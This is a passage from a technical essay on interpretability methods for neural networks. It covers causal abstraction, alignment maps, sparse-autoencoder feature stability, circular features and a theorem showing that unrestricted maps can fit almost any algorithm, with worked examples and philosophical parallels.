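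Let T be any invertible function, linear or not, that gives the states of a layer new coordinates. The theorem is that T preserves every causal abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it recodes each block separately and then, at most, reorders the coordinates. The researcher must track where each block's coordinates end up. Preserving an abstraction here means more than keeping the results of matching interventions in agreement, which any invertible T does if the researcher also translates the interventions. Each variable must also keep a block of its own, and setting the variable must still mean overwriting that block with a constant.

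In one half of the proof, T recodes each block separately. A block held constant in the old coordinates is then also constant in the new ones, and undoing the recoding gives the value of the variable. The other half considers the most detailed algorithm possible, in which each variable is the complete value of a block. T preserves this algorithm only if each old block can be computed from a single new one. Since T is invertible, it must then recode each block separately, apart from reordering the blocks. Whole blocks are therefore the stable units. An intervention on one coordinate inside a block may not be preserved, because "the first coordinate" may refer to a different quantity after the recoding.

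The exclusive or (xor) gives a counterexample when a change of coordinates mixes blocks. Let x₁ and x₂ be binary variables, each with its own block, and let the new coordinates be y₁ = x₁ xor x₂ and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 in the old coordinates means overwriting one coordinate with a constant. Because x₁ is 0 exactly when y₁ equals y₂, the same intervention in the new coordinates means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁. The variables also no longer have separate blocks, since recovering x₁ takes both y₁ and y₂, and recovering x₂ takes y₂.

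This is compatible with the perfect IIA of an algorithm that stores x₂ and x₁ xor x₂, because that algorithm has different variables. The theorem assumes a fixed algorithm, so it can show which coordinates work for x₁ and x₂, but not whether x₁ and x₂ are the right variables.

An algorithm may also still match the coordinates after a change that mixes the blocks. For example, four binary coordinates might form two blocks, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), with an algorithm whose variables are x₁ xor x₂ and x₃ xor x₄. If we replace x₁ with x₁ xor x₃, and x₂ with x₂ xor x₃, the first block now contains information from the second. But x₃ cancels out, so the first variable is still the exclusive or of the first two coordinates. Because a coarse algorithm can fail to reveal such mixing, one successful alignment is weak evidence that the blocks are intact. A coarse algorithm also doesn't specify how to carry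 out an intervention. An experimenter can set x₁ xor x₂ to 1 by setting the first block to either (0, 1) or (1, 0).

The theorem assumes that the blocks and the algorithm are given, that they correspond exactly, and that the models at both levels are deterministic. It covers only interventions that set complete blocks, and it doesn't show how to find the blocks in a real network.

The accompanying experiment is small and uses synthetic data. Zaghw and colleagues generated the data from two pairs of hidden numbers, (s₁, u₁) and (s₂, u₂), by expanding each pair into five terms and mixing all the terms into ten observed numbers. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and rebuild it, to represent these data with two blocks of two dimensions each. The algorithm's variables were s₁ and s₂. They then chose edits in one reference autoencoder, translated them block by block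 into autoencoders trained from other seeds, and compared the results with the data that changing only s₁ or s₂ would produce.

The squared error, as a share of the data's variance, was about 0.0074 in the reference autoencoder and between 0.0093 and 0.0119 in the others, not much more than the error of about 0.008 from rebuilding unedited data. But only four of the ten other autoencoders were included, because the remaining six rebuilt the data with errors of about 0.10, above the limit of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance. The experiment is therefore evidence that edits transfer between autoencoders that have learned the data well, when the architecture matches how the data was generated.

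### Subspaces that recur while their directions change

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on real language models show a similar pattern. When a feature from an SAE trained with one random seed is missing from the dictionary of an SAE trained with another, the second dictionary may lack that part of activation space or may cover it with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

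They trained 96 SAEs on the activations of layer 7 of GPT-2, presenting the same data in the same order so that only the initial weights differed. Each SAE had a dictionary of 16,384 directions and used 64 of them for each activation. A direction counted as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Roughly half the directions were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries. Between 8 and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. With more training, the share of unstable directions levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

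Effective rank measures how many dimensions a set of directions uses. For the unstable directions, it was 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with 80 to 81 per cent for equally large sets of stable directions. The main dimensions of the unstable set from one seed accounted well for the unstable sets from other seeds. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another, with an F1 score of about 0.7. The F1 score combines misses and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

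The subspace is "low-dimensional" only in a relative sense, since 59 per cent of 768 is about 450 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain, on average, 59 per cent of the squared length of any direction, so subspaces from different seeds would overlap a lot by chance alone. The classifier is better evidence of a shared region. If a tenth of the directions are unstable, labelling them all as unstable would give an F1 score of only about 0.2.

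Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic example with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Of these, 80 point in unrelated directions and 20 lie in a single plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the directions they learned for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspaces spanned by those learned directions were still more similar than chance would explain. Because the 20 features share a plane, many different sums of them are nearly equal, so other sets of directions in that plane can reconstruct the activations about as well. Sparsity usually helps fix an SAE's axes, but it does little to narrow the choice here.

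The unstable features of GPT-2 also had less effect on the network. Removing a sample of stable features harmed its next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often (at 0.18 per cent of positions, compared with 0.44 per cent), but the larger number removed more than made up for this. Features with larger causal effects therefore tend to be more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable feature, and many of them respond to superficial patterns, such as words that start with "Tro".

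### Separate predictions for parts of a subspace

An algorithm that makes different predictions for different parts of a subspace can remove some of the freedom to rotate its axes. Geiger and colleagues tested for such parts by learning a second rotation inside a subspace that DAS had already found. In one experiment, they used a version of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word (for example, "taxi" instead of "car"). A subspace of layer 9 seemed to represent whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But with the second rotation, they found that part of this subspace represented the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the apparent representation of entailment was a pair of separately stored word identities.

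The same test gave a different result for the network that compares two pairs of objects. Inside the subspace for "the first pair matches", the search for the first object's identity reached an IIA of only about 0.50, which is chance, so that subspace seems to represent the relation itself. Intervening on the whole subspace had appeared to succeed in both networks, and only testing a prediction about part of the subspace could distinguish the two cases.

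Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of something without changing the others. For cities, the attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The cause test swaps the proposed continent feature from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of", and the model should then answer "Asia". The isolation test makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". A subspace that carries both continent and language can pass the cause test but will fail the isolation test.

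Ordinary DAS, which trains only for the cause test, changed the target attribute in 73.0 per cent of cases for cities outside its training set, but left the other attributes unchanged in only 51.3 per cent. Huang and colleagues then trained a version for both tests. It changed the target attribute less often, in 57.1 per cent of cases, but preserved the others in 89.8 per cent. Adding the isolation test to training thus led to quite different subspaces.

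Some attributes were hard to separate, notably country from language and latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods struggled with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause lies in the model, but the methods also share a restriction. Each swaps either individual units or a subspace and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Suppose one attribute depends on h₁ and another on h₁ + h₂. Raising h₁ and lowering h₂ by the same amount would change the first attribute without changing the second. But a swap that always gives h₁ its source value must include the whole h₁ axis, so it will usually change h₁ + h₂ as well. Some other intervention may therefore separate attributes that these methods fail to separate.

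Passing both tests would still not fix the axes completely. It would divide a large block into smaller blocks, one for each attribute, but the projection argument would apply inside each one.

### Axes that the architecture favours

A network's architecture can favour certain axes even without an algorithm, usually because some operation acts on each unit separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Rotating before ReLU therefore changes the result, even if we reverse the rotation afterwards. The only linear changes that can always be undone after ReLU are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number.

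Researchers call axes that an architecture favours in this way a privileged basis. *AERO* (2024) explains that a layer without such an operation has no privileged basis, and its representation can rotate freely.

Language models have both kinds of layer. Most are transformers, in which every component takes its input from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its output to the same list. Many normalise the stream with RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, so applying one shared rotation to all the weight matrices connected to the residual stream leaves the model's function exactly unchanged (*ARO*, 2026). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that normalisation rules out stretching or shearing the stream, so the angles between directions in it aren't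 arbitrary, even if the axes are.

In line with this, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports privileged axes inside a transformer's attention and MLP components, but not in the residual stream. Attention components move information between words, and MLP components apply a nonlinear function to each unit. The residual stream may still acquire favoured axes in practice, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) mentions two possible reasons: normalisation layers often multiply each unit by its own learned factor, and Adam, a common training algorithm, adjusts the weights in a way that depends on the axes.

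If the residual stream can be rotated freely, models trained from different seeds may have different rotations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes, from experiments on small transformers, that models with the same architecture compute the same function up to such a rotation. A steering vector from one model would then work in another only after a rotation, except along directions fixed by shared input or output weights. Even if this hypothesis about differences between models is right, it would not make any axis the correct one within a single model.

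A privileged basis is a reason to examine individual units, but its axes need not match the variables of an algorithm. The network that compares pairs of objects applies ReLU to every unit, yet rotated axes matched its algorithm much better than individual units did. The projection argument also holds whatever operation comes next, so privileged axes don't affect it.

### Features that may have no preferred axes

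Some features may have no underlying axes to find. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. Their example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of places, and their example of parts that are never active together is breeds of dog, each with its own direction. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way.

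Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping similar directions in SAE dictionaries and examining the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in calendar order around one circle and the months around another. Their intervention experiments indicate that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days or months.

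A circle has no preferred axes. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each later day is about 51 degrees further round, a day at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). Moving forward two days rotates the point by about 103 degrees, and each new coordinate depends on both old ones. The same dependence holds on any perpendicular axes, and turning the axes by the angle between consecutive days only changes which day each pair of coordinates represents.

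Swapping a single coordinate gives a point that matches no day. Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday at about (−0.90, 0.43). Swapping in both of Thursday's coordinates turns Monday into Thursday. Swapping in only the first gives (−0.90, 0), slightly inside the circle and halfway between Thursday and Friday. Swapping in only the second gives (1, 0.43), slightly outside the circle and between Monday and Tuesday. Each swap may well change the model's answer, but neither coordinate corresponds to a separate property of the day.

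The definition of an irreducible feature is statistical, and it doesn't always match the results of causal tests. Latitude and longitude, the example of a feature that splits into independent parts, are also one of the pairs that Huang and colleagues found hard to separate by intervention. A reducible feature can also lack preferred axes. If the activations form a round Gaussian cloud, the coordinates are independent on every pair of perpendicular axes, so the definition doesn't single out any pair.

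Features of this kind may explain some of the disagreement between SAEs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent a curve. It can use a small group of directions that together span the subspace containing the curve, or many directions that are each active along one stretch of it. Either way can reconstruct the activations well, so SAEs trained from different seeds may learn different but equally valid dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs mix the two in practice.

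It is less clear that models treat the weekday circle as a continuous ring. Bhalla and colleagues report that model outputs change smoothly as they steer from the centre of one day's activations to the centre of the next day's. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered around the circle in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. Steering in layer 28, near the end of the network, changed the output more smoothly. This difference between layers could reconcile the two results, because late layers mainly represent the model's prediction, which can shift gradually from one day to another.

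Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything that might lie between the days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had suggested the time of day, because phrases such as "early" and "late" moved the activation towards the neighbouring day. In the new experiments, the hour moved it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as the hour did. Steering along the circle hardly affected the model's predicted hour, but steering equally far in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. In almost 33,000 excerpts of ordinary text, the activations stayed in seven clusters.

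Seven discrete states still don't provide two preferred axes. A single variable with seven values describes them better, and this is their only factorization in Garrabrant's sense, because the number of states must equal the product of the number of values each variable can take, and seven is prime. The twelve months could also be described by the quarter of the year and the month's position within it. The months' arrangement in a circle doesn't show whether a model uses these two variables, but intervening separately on the quarter and the position could.

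## Why an unrestricted alignment map can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tries only rotations, but an alignment map can be any invertible function. A researcher who suspects that a network stores a variable nonlinearly has good reason to try more flexible maps. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, nearly every algorithm that gives the right answers passes the causal test.

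### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem is about what the paper calls an input-restricted distributed abstraction. An algorithm is one for a given network if:

- each layer has an invertible map that gives its activations new coordinates, except that the network's inputs and outputs stay as they are;
- each intermediate variable of the algorithm has one or more coordinates to itself, which determine its value (some coordinates may be left over);
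- changing variables in the algorithm and the matching coordinates in the network always leads to the same output, as long as each new value comes from a run on some input.

The last condition covers ordinary interchange interventions and nested ones, in which the source run itself contains a swap. This condition is roughly what researchers test when they measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

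According to the theorem, any algorithm is an abstraction of this kind of any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. For every layer and every output, some activation of that layer leads the network to that output without a tie.
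4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a unit of its own, in an order that respects the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The assumption that inputs are countable is easy to accept, since it holds for text and digital images. Real-valued inputs are uncountable in principle, but a computer can represent only finitely many of them.

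The assumption that different inputs produce different activations is more demanding. ReLU or a narrow layer may discard information, which can give different inputs the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations. Their proof ignores rounding and applies to the activations at all the words of a text taken together. They conjecture that the same holds for the activation at a single word. They found no two inputs with the same activations in the small networks they tested.

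A language model has far fewer dimensions than words in its vocabulary, so it may never be able to rank some words first. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice. For outputs that the task uses, reachability nearly follows from assuming that the network solves the task, because an input with a given correct answer already produces, in every layer, an activation that leads to that answer.

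The other two assumptions limit "any algorithm" to algorithms that compute the same function as the network and have no more sequential steps than the network has layers. The theorem therefore covers different ways of computing the same function, which are the alternatives a causal test is supposed to distinguish.

### A map for four inputs

The two-unit "and" network is small enough that we can carry out the construction by hand. It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

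We can choose an algorithm that this network clearly doesn't run. Its only intermediate variable, V, is a copy of x₂. The algorithm compares V with x₂ and outputs the value of "x₁ and x₂" if they agree, or "true" if they differ. Without interventions they always agree, so the algorithm is correct on all four inputs. An interchange intervention replaces V but not x₂, so it can make them differ and force the output to "true".

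The network only adds two numbers and checks the sum against a threshold, so it never makes that comparison. The algorithm would score poorly in a search over rotations that gives V one dimension. No rotation predicts more than 10 of the 16 base-source pairs, and swapping a null direction, which never changes the answer, also gets 10.

An unrestricted map can do better. We number the inputs and use each input's number for both new coordinates, y₁ and y₂:

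| Input (x₁, x₂) | Activation (h₁, h₂) | New coordinates (y₁, y₂) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | (2, 2) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | (3, 3) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | (4, 4) | 1 |

The coordinate y₁ represents V. V is 0 when y₁ is 1 or 3, and 1 when y₁ is 2 or 4. The coordinate y₂ doesn't represent any variable.

An interchange intervention on V copies y₁ from the source to the base. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (0, 1), the coordinates change from (1, 1) to (2, 1). No input produces this mixed state, so we can choose which activation it stands for. Its coordinates give us enough information to choose, because y₁ identifies the source and y₂ identifies the base. Here the copy is 1 and the original is 0, so the algorithm outputs "true". So we let (2, 1) stand for an activation that the network maps to "true", such as (2,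 0), for which the output is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2.

There are twelve mixed states. The table gives the activation we assign to each, with the network's answer:

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no change | (2, 0), true | (−1, 0), false | (3, 0), true |
| (0, 1) | (4, 0), true | no change | (5, 0), true | (−2, 0), false |
| (1, 0) | (−3, 0), false | (6, 0), true | no change | (7, 0), true |
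| (1, 1) | (8, 0), true | (9, 0), true | (10, 0), true | no change |

These twelve activations differ from one another and from the four original ones, so the map now pairs 16 activations with 16 points in the new coordinates. The two sets don't overlap, so we can complete the map by having it swap each activation with its partner and leave every other point of the plane where it is. Applying the map twice returns every point to its original position, so the map is invertible.

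All 16 pairings now give the answer that the algorithm predicts, so the IIA is 100 per cent. The network contributes only the fact that some activations lead to "true" and others to "false". We did the comparison between the copy and the original when we filled in the table. To fit a different algorithm, we would only have to change how V depends on y₁ and which mixed states lead to "true".

This map is very irregular, since it moves 32 isolated points and nothing else. Even requiring a smooth map would not exclude the algorithm, because in two or more dimensions a smooth invertible map can take any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length.

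### Where the proof needs each assumption

Suppose the hidden layer stored only x₁ + x₂, so that the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) had the same activation. With (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm outputs "false" for the base (0, 1), because the copy still agrees, and "true" for the base (1, 0). The network would produce the same output for both bases under any map, so at least one of these predictions would be wrong. Even an unrestricted map therefore can't fit every algorithm to a layer that discards information.

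The construction also needs a coordinate that the swap doesn't change. If the layer had only one unit, swapping V would replace the whole activation, and the network would always give the source's answer. And if no activation led to "true", there would be nowhere to send the nine mixed states that should produce that answer.

Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, so the network gives its usual answer, and no map can correct that answer if it is wrong. Swaps between different inputs could still produce outputs that match the algorithm's, which helps explain how flexible maps can score well on networks that can't do the task.

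The map doesn't run out of activations because the set of inputs is countable. The network's calculations are continuous, so if an activation leads to some output without a tie, all activations close enough to it lead to the same output. Each output therefore has uncountably many activations that lead to it. Countably many inputs produce only countably many mixed states, so there is always an unused activation for each mixed state.

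For an algorithm with variables in several layers, the proof works from the input towards the output, leaving layers without variables unchanged. In a layer with variables, each new coordinate alone identifies the whole history of the run, meaning the input and any earlier swaps. The left-over coordinate preserves this record when an experimenter swaps the others. A state that mixes coordinates from different runs then determines what the algorithm would answer, and the map assigns that state an unused activation that leads to the same answer. This works across successive layers only if activations that result from swaps also remain distinct as they pass through the network.

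### What a perfect score shows

If a researcher searches all invertible maps and finds one with a perfect score for an algorithm, the score is no evidence for that algorithm over any other that computes the same function and fits into the layers. The five assumptions guarantee that a perfect-scoring map exists for each of these algorithms, and this is known before anyone examines the network's activations.

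Satisfying the causal efficacy criterion is not evidence for a feature either. In the example, y₁ satisfies even the stricter form of the criterion, because replacing its value changes the output exactly as predicted, but y₁ is only an arbitrary number that identifies the input.

Searches over restricted maps can still be informative despite the theorem. In the example, a search over rotations would have rejected the algorithm with the alarm. In the trained network that compares two pairs of objects, rotations distinguished between two algorithms that compute the same function. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows separately that linear maps can mislead in other ways.

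The theorem proves that a perfect map exists but doesn't show that a search will find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe the map as a form of extreme overfitting. Constructing it requires knowing every activation, the network's response to it, and the algorithm's answer after every swap. A map built from a sample of inputs may fail on the rest. If the "and" network received a fifth input, the map above would most likely leave that input's activation unchanged, so y₁ would equal h₁, which has no particular connection with a copy of x₂. Whether training finds maps that work on new inputs has to be tested by experiment, and experiments with flexible maps have produced both successes and failures.

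### Rocks, walls and counterfactuals

Philosophers of mind have debated a similar problem since the 1980s. If having a mind means carrying out the right computation, then which physical systems have minds depends on what counts as carrying one out. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. John Searle argued that, under the right interpretation, his wall runs the word processor WordStar.

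*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's construction. Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and the system is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its states in the seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇. We then let A correspond to "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B to "s₂, s₄ or s₆". Under this mapping, the rock goes through the sequence A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires. As with the map for four inputs, the match comes almost entirely from how we chose the mapping.

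The usual reply is that an implementation has to support counterfactuals. If the rock had been in one of the A states under slightly different conditions, it might not have moved to a B state. Putnam's mapping also doesn't cover states that the automaton could have entered but didn't on this run. Chalmers therefore requires every transition in the automaton's rules, including those that never occur, to correspond to a reliable causal transition in the system.

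This requirement defeats Putnam's argument about the rock but not the theorem about networks. Interchange interventions test counterfactuals, because they show what the network would do if part of its state were different, and the map for four inputs passes every such test.

Chalmers found a gap in the counterfactual reply, and his result closely resembles the theorem. He showed that a system with the right outputs for every sequence of inputs implements every automaton with the same behaviour, provided that it also has a memory that records all its inputs and a dial, which is a part that stays in whatever state it starts in. The memory has the same role as the assumption of distinct activations, and the right outputs correspond to the assumption that the network solves the task. For example, a device that always outputs zero would, with a memory and a dial, implement a program that checks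 whether each input is prime and then outputs zero either way.

To avoid this result, Chalmers turned to automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system must behave correctly for every combination of their values. A false implementation is still possible if each component records the complete previous state of all of them. But with three components, the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps, they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, so no realistic system could work this way.

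The theorem's proof uses the same trick, since each new coordinate identifies the whole history of a run. The proof avoids the explosion because its coordinates are real numbers with unlimited precision, so a single coordinate can encode a history of any finite length.

Requiring separate regions would exclude the map for four inputs, in which y₁ depends on both hidden units. Chalmers warned that if an "arbitrary global mapping" sets the value of each component, the components no longer act as independent parts. But a rotated coordinate also depends on many units, so a strict rule about separate regions would also reject the rotation that fits the network for comparing pairs of objects, one of the best-supported descriptions of a trained network. Chalmers left open whether a weaker independence condition would be enough.

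Shagrir (2012), however, argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories designed to block universal implementation are still consistent with a weaker version of the result.

### Which translations to admit

According to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, defenders of computational theories of mind have generally accepted that an unrestricted mapping makes implementation trivial, and have responded by adding constraints. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) instead define implementation relative to a class of admissible translations, where a translation is an invertible change of variables. They accept the theorem and describe it as an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones.

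They think the constructed maps have everything needed to control a network. Such a map specifies how to bring about whatever the algorithm predicts, and it lets an experimenter change one variable without disturbing the others. They are therefore inclined to keep a minimal notion of implementation that allows any translation, and to say that many true claims of implementation explain very little.

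Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two algorithms for comparing two pairs of objects. One checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. The other checks whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The algorithms can be translated into each other, because the final answer and the first pair's result together determine the second pair's result. But to reproduce the effect of changing only the first pair's result in the first algorithm, an experimenter using the second has to set that result and also replace the rule for the final answer, so that it depends on the new value and the second pair. They think that if a child solved the task with the second algorithm, we might not want to explain the child's success by the first.

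In their view, such intuitions come from what we expect of an explanation. We usually want it not only to account for a fixed list of answers but also to predict what a system will do with new inputs, after further training, or on a task whose boundaries are vague. If a child compares shapes and faces with the first algorithm and can tell up from down, we expect the child to be able to compare arrows too. This works only if a pair of arrows sets the same internal variable to the right value. Geiger and colleagues expect this if the variable is "native to how the system works", and think it unlikely if the variable is foreign to the system.

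If researchers have to identify a network's native variables, the ones it really uses, before they can decide which translations to admit, then the restriction assumes the decomposition they were trying to find. Sutter and colleagues describe a similar circularity. Researchers would like to use causal abstraction to find out whether networks store information in single neurons, linear subspaces or some non-linear form, but each choice of alignment map already assumes an answer.

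Ruling out the unwanted maps as unnatural or complicated is still circular. The map for four inputs is complicated if we start from h₁ and h₂, but someone who started from y₁ and y₂ would find h₁ and h₂ equally complicated. Chalmers declined to dismiss Putnam's states as unnatural for a related reason. He saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule them out.

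The architecture gives a better reason to start from h₁ and h₂. The "and" network adds these two numbers in its next step, regardless of which features anyone proposes. A layer that computes weighted sums can pick out any linear coordinate in one step, but would need a lookup table to recover y₁. Geiger and colleagues mention ease of reading as a partial defence of linear maps, and this defence doesn't depend on a prior list of features. But it supports linear maps in general, so it doesn't determine which axes to choose inside a subspace.

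It is also only a presumption, because several layers together can use information that isn't linear. Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time, and Geiger and colleagues cite small ones that store each symbol's identity in a direction and its position in an order of magnitude, but they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. They also expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of systems and tasks, so they don't propose one class of translations for every case.

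A researcher can also avoid the circularity by learning a map from some inputs and testing it on others, which doesn't require knowing the native variables in advance. *Caio Petroncini's Shortform* suggests something related about physical computers. A processor's mapping from voltages to bits is fixed before any program runs, whereas Putnam's mapping relies on knowing what the computation will do. Taken literally, a ban on using the algorithm to construct the map would also exclude DAS, which learns its rotation from the algorithm's predictions. A test on new inputs is less strict, because it only requires the map to stay fixed once the researcher has learned it.

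But requiring maps to pass such a test doesn't avoid the theorem, which applies to all possible inputs together, including those the researcher holds back. Under the theorem's assumptions, every algorithm it covers has some invertible map that works perfectly on new inputs too. A failed prediction counts against the map that a search found, and which map a search finds from limited data depends on which maps it favours. Researchers therefore still need an assumption about how networks store variables, although it may now be part of the search method instead of an explicit rule.

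The standard Geiger and colleagues propose is thus a principled requirement on explanations, and it needn't presuppose one decomposition. But it may not single one out either, since the pair x₁ and (x₁ xor x₂) predicts a network's output on new inputs just as well as the pair x₁ and x₂.

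## What flexible maps find in untrained and incapable networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. They trained alignment maps of increasing flexibility on several networks, including some with random weights and some that had failed to learn the task. They scored each map by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on interventions not used to train it.

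### From single units to reversible networks

The least flexible map in these experiments is the identity, which leaves the activations as they are. With this map, each variable of the algorithm must correspond to a group of whole units, and the search builds each group by repeatedly adding the unit that most improves the fit. Orthogonal maps are more flexible. They consist of the rotations used in distributed alignment search (DAS), along with reflections. The most flexible maps are reversible neural networks, or RevNets.

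A RevNet layer splits an activation into two halves, a and b. It applies a small neural network to b and adds the result to a, then applies another to the new a and adds the result to b. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order recovers the original activation. For example, if a is 2, b is 3 and the amount added is b², the new a is 11, and subtracting 3² gives 2 again. The small networks don't have to be invertible, so they can compute complicated functions. Sutter and colleagues varied the size of the map by using one to ten of these layers and changing the width of the small networks. They also varied how many coordinates each variable received.

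### Comparing two pairs of objects

The first task was again to compare two pairs of objects, answering "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Each object was a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units and was right more than 99 per cent of the time. Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms, which store:

- whether each pair matches;
- only whether the first pair matches;
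- a copy of the first object.

With rotations, the IIA of the two algorithms that store matches fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network has largely combined the two comparisons into an answer by then. The distances between activations also suggest this. In the third layer, the closest activations with different answers were 0.089 apart on average, while the closest with different match results were 0.015 apart. In the first layer, the distances were more similar, at 0.024 and 0.011.

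With ten-layer RevNets, the drop disappeared, and both algorithms scored close to 100 per cent in every layer. The third layer evidently still contains the separate match results, but in a form that a rotation can't easily manipulate. A claim that the network stores a variable in one layer but not another may therefore hold only for one family of maps.

The largest maps also reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on the first layer of a network with random weights, in the best of five runs. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

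The theorem doesn't cover this case because the untrained network doesn't solve the task. No map can correct the errors the network makes when nobody intervenes. IIA didn't reflect those errors because every training and test case for this task included a swap. A researcher who also checked the network's ordinary accuracy would reject the alignment. That check wouldn't help with the trained network, because it answers correctly whichever algorithm the researcher proposes.

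### The algorithm that did not fit

The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50 per cent under all three kinds of map, although the theorem implies that some map should fit it. The layers probably retained the first object's identity, because Sutter and colleagues found that no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activation.

Sutter and colleagues then checked how well the map fitted its own training data. Its IIA there was at most 0.55 with 1.28 million training interventions, but above 0.99 with only 1,000. They conclude that the RevNet probably didn't have enough capacity for such a complicated map. The task was also harder because activations were closer together than the inputs that produced them. The closest inputs were 0.085 apart, but the closest activations in the third layer were only 0.0003 apart.

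In practice, "any algorithm fits" was true of the algorithms that store one or two yes-or-no facts, but not of the copying algorithm, which stores four exact numbers. A larger map or longer training might have succeeded, so this failure is not clear evidence against the copying algorithm. But it may partly reflect what the network learned. Some alignment with the copying algorithm appeared during the first half of the network's training, especially in the third layer, and faded in the second half, perhaps because the network was compressing details it no longer needed.

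### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

With an ordinary trained network, nobody knows which algorithm is the right one. Sutter and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks to use a particular algorithm. The input was three pairs of objects, and the correct answer was "true" if the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. Two algorithms solve this task:

- *And-or-and* computes whether the first and second pairs both match, and whether the second and third both match. It answers "true" if either result is true.
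- *And-or* computes whether the second pair matches, and whether the first or third does. It answers "true" if both results are true.

One network was trained to store the variables of and-or-and in fixed groups of units in its second layer, and another was trained to do the same with and-or. Each network was then searched for both algorithms.

| Algorithm the network learned | Map | IIA of and-or-and | IIA of and-or |
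|---|---|---|---|
| And-or-and | Rotation | Perfect | About 0.75 |
| And-or-and | RevNet | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| And-or | Rotation | About 0.65 | Perfect |
| And-or | RevNet | Perfect | Perfect |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while RevNets did not distinguish the two algorithms. This is the clearest evidence that a high score from a flexible map can be misleading, because the right answer was known in advance. It is weaker evidence for rotations, because the training had placed the variables in separate units, where a rotation could easily find them. An ordinary network might store its variables differently.

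The results also show that a network trained to use one algorithm can retain information that only the other algorithm needs. If the second pair doesn't match, both variables of and-or-and are false, whether or not the other pairs match. But if an experimenter then changes and-or's variable for the second pair to "true", the answer should depend on whether the first or third pair matches. A layer that held only the variables of and-or-and would not contain this information.

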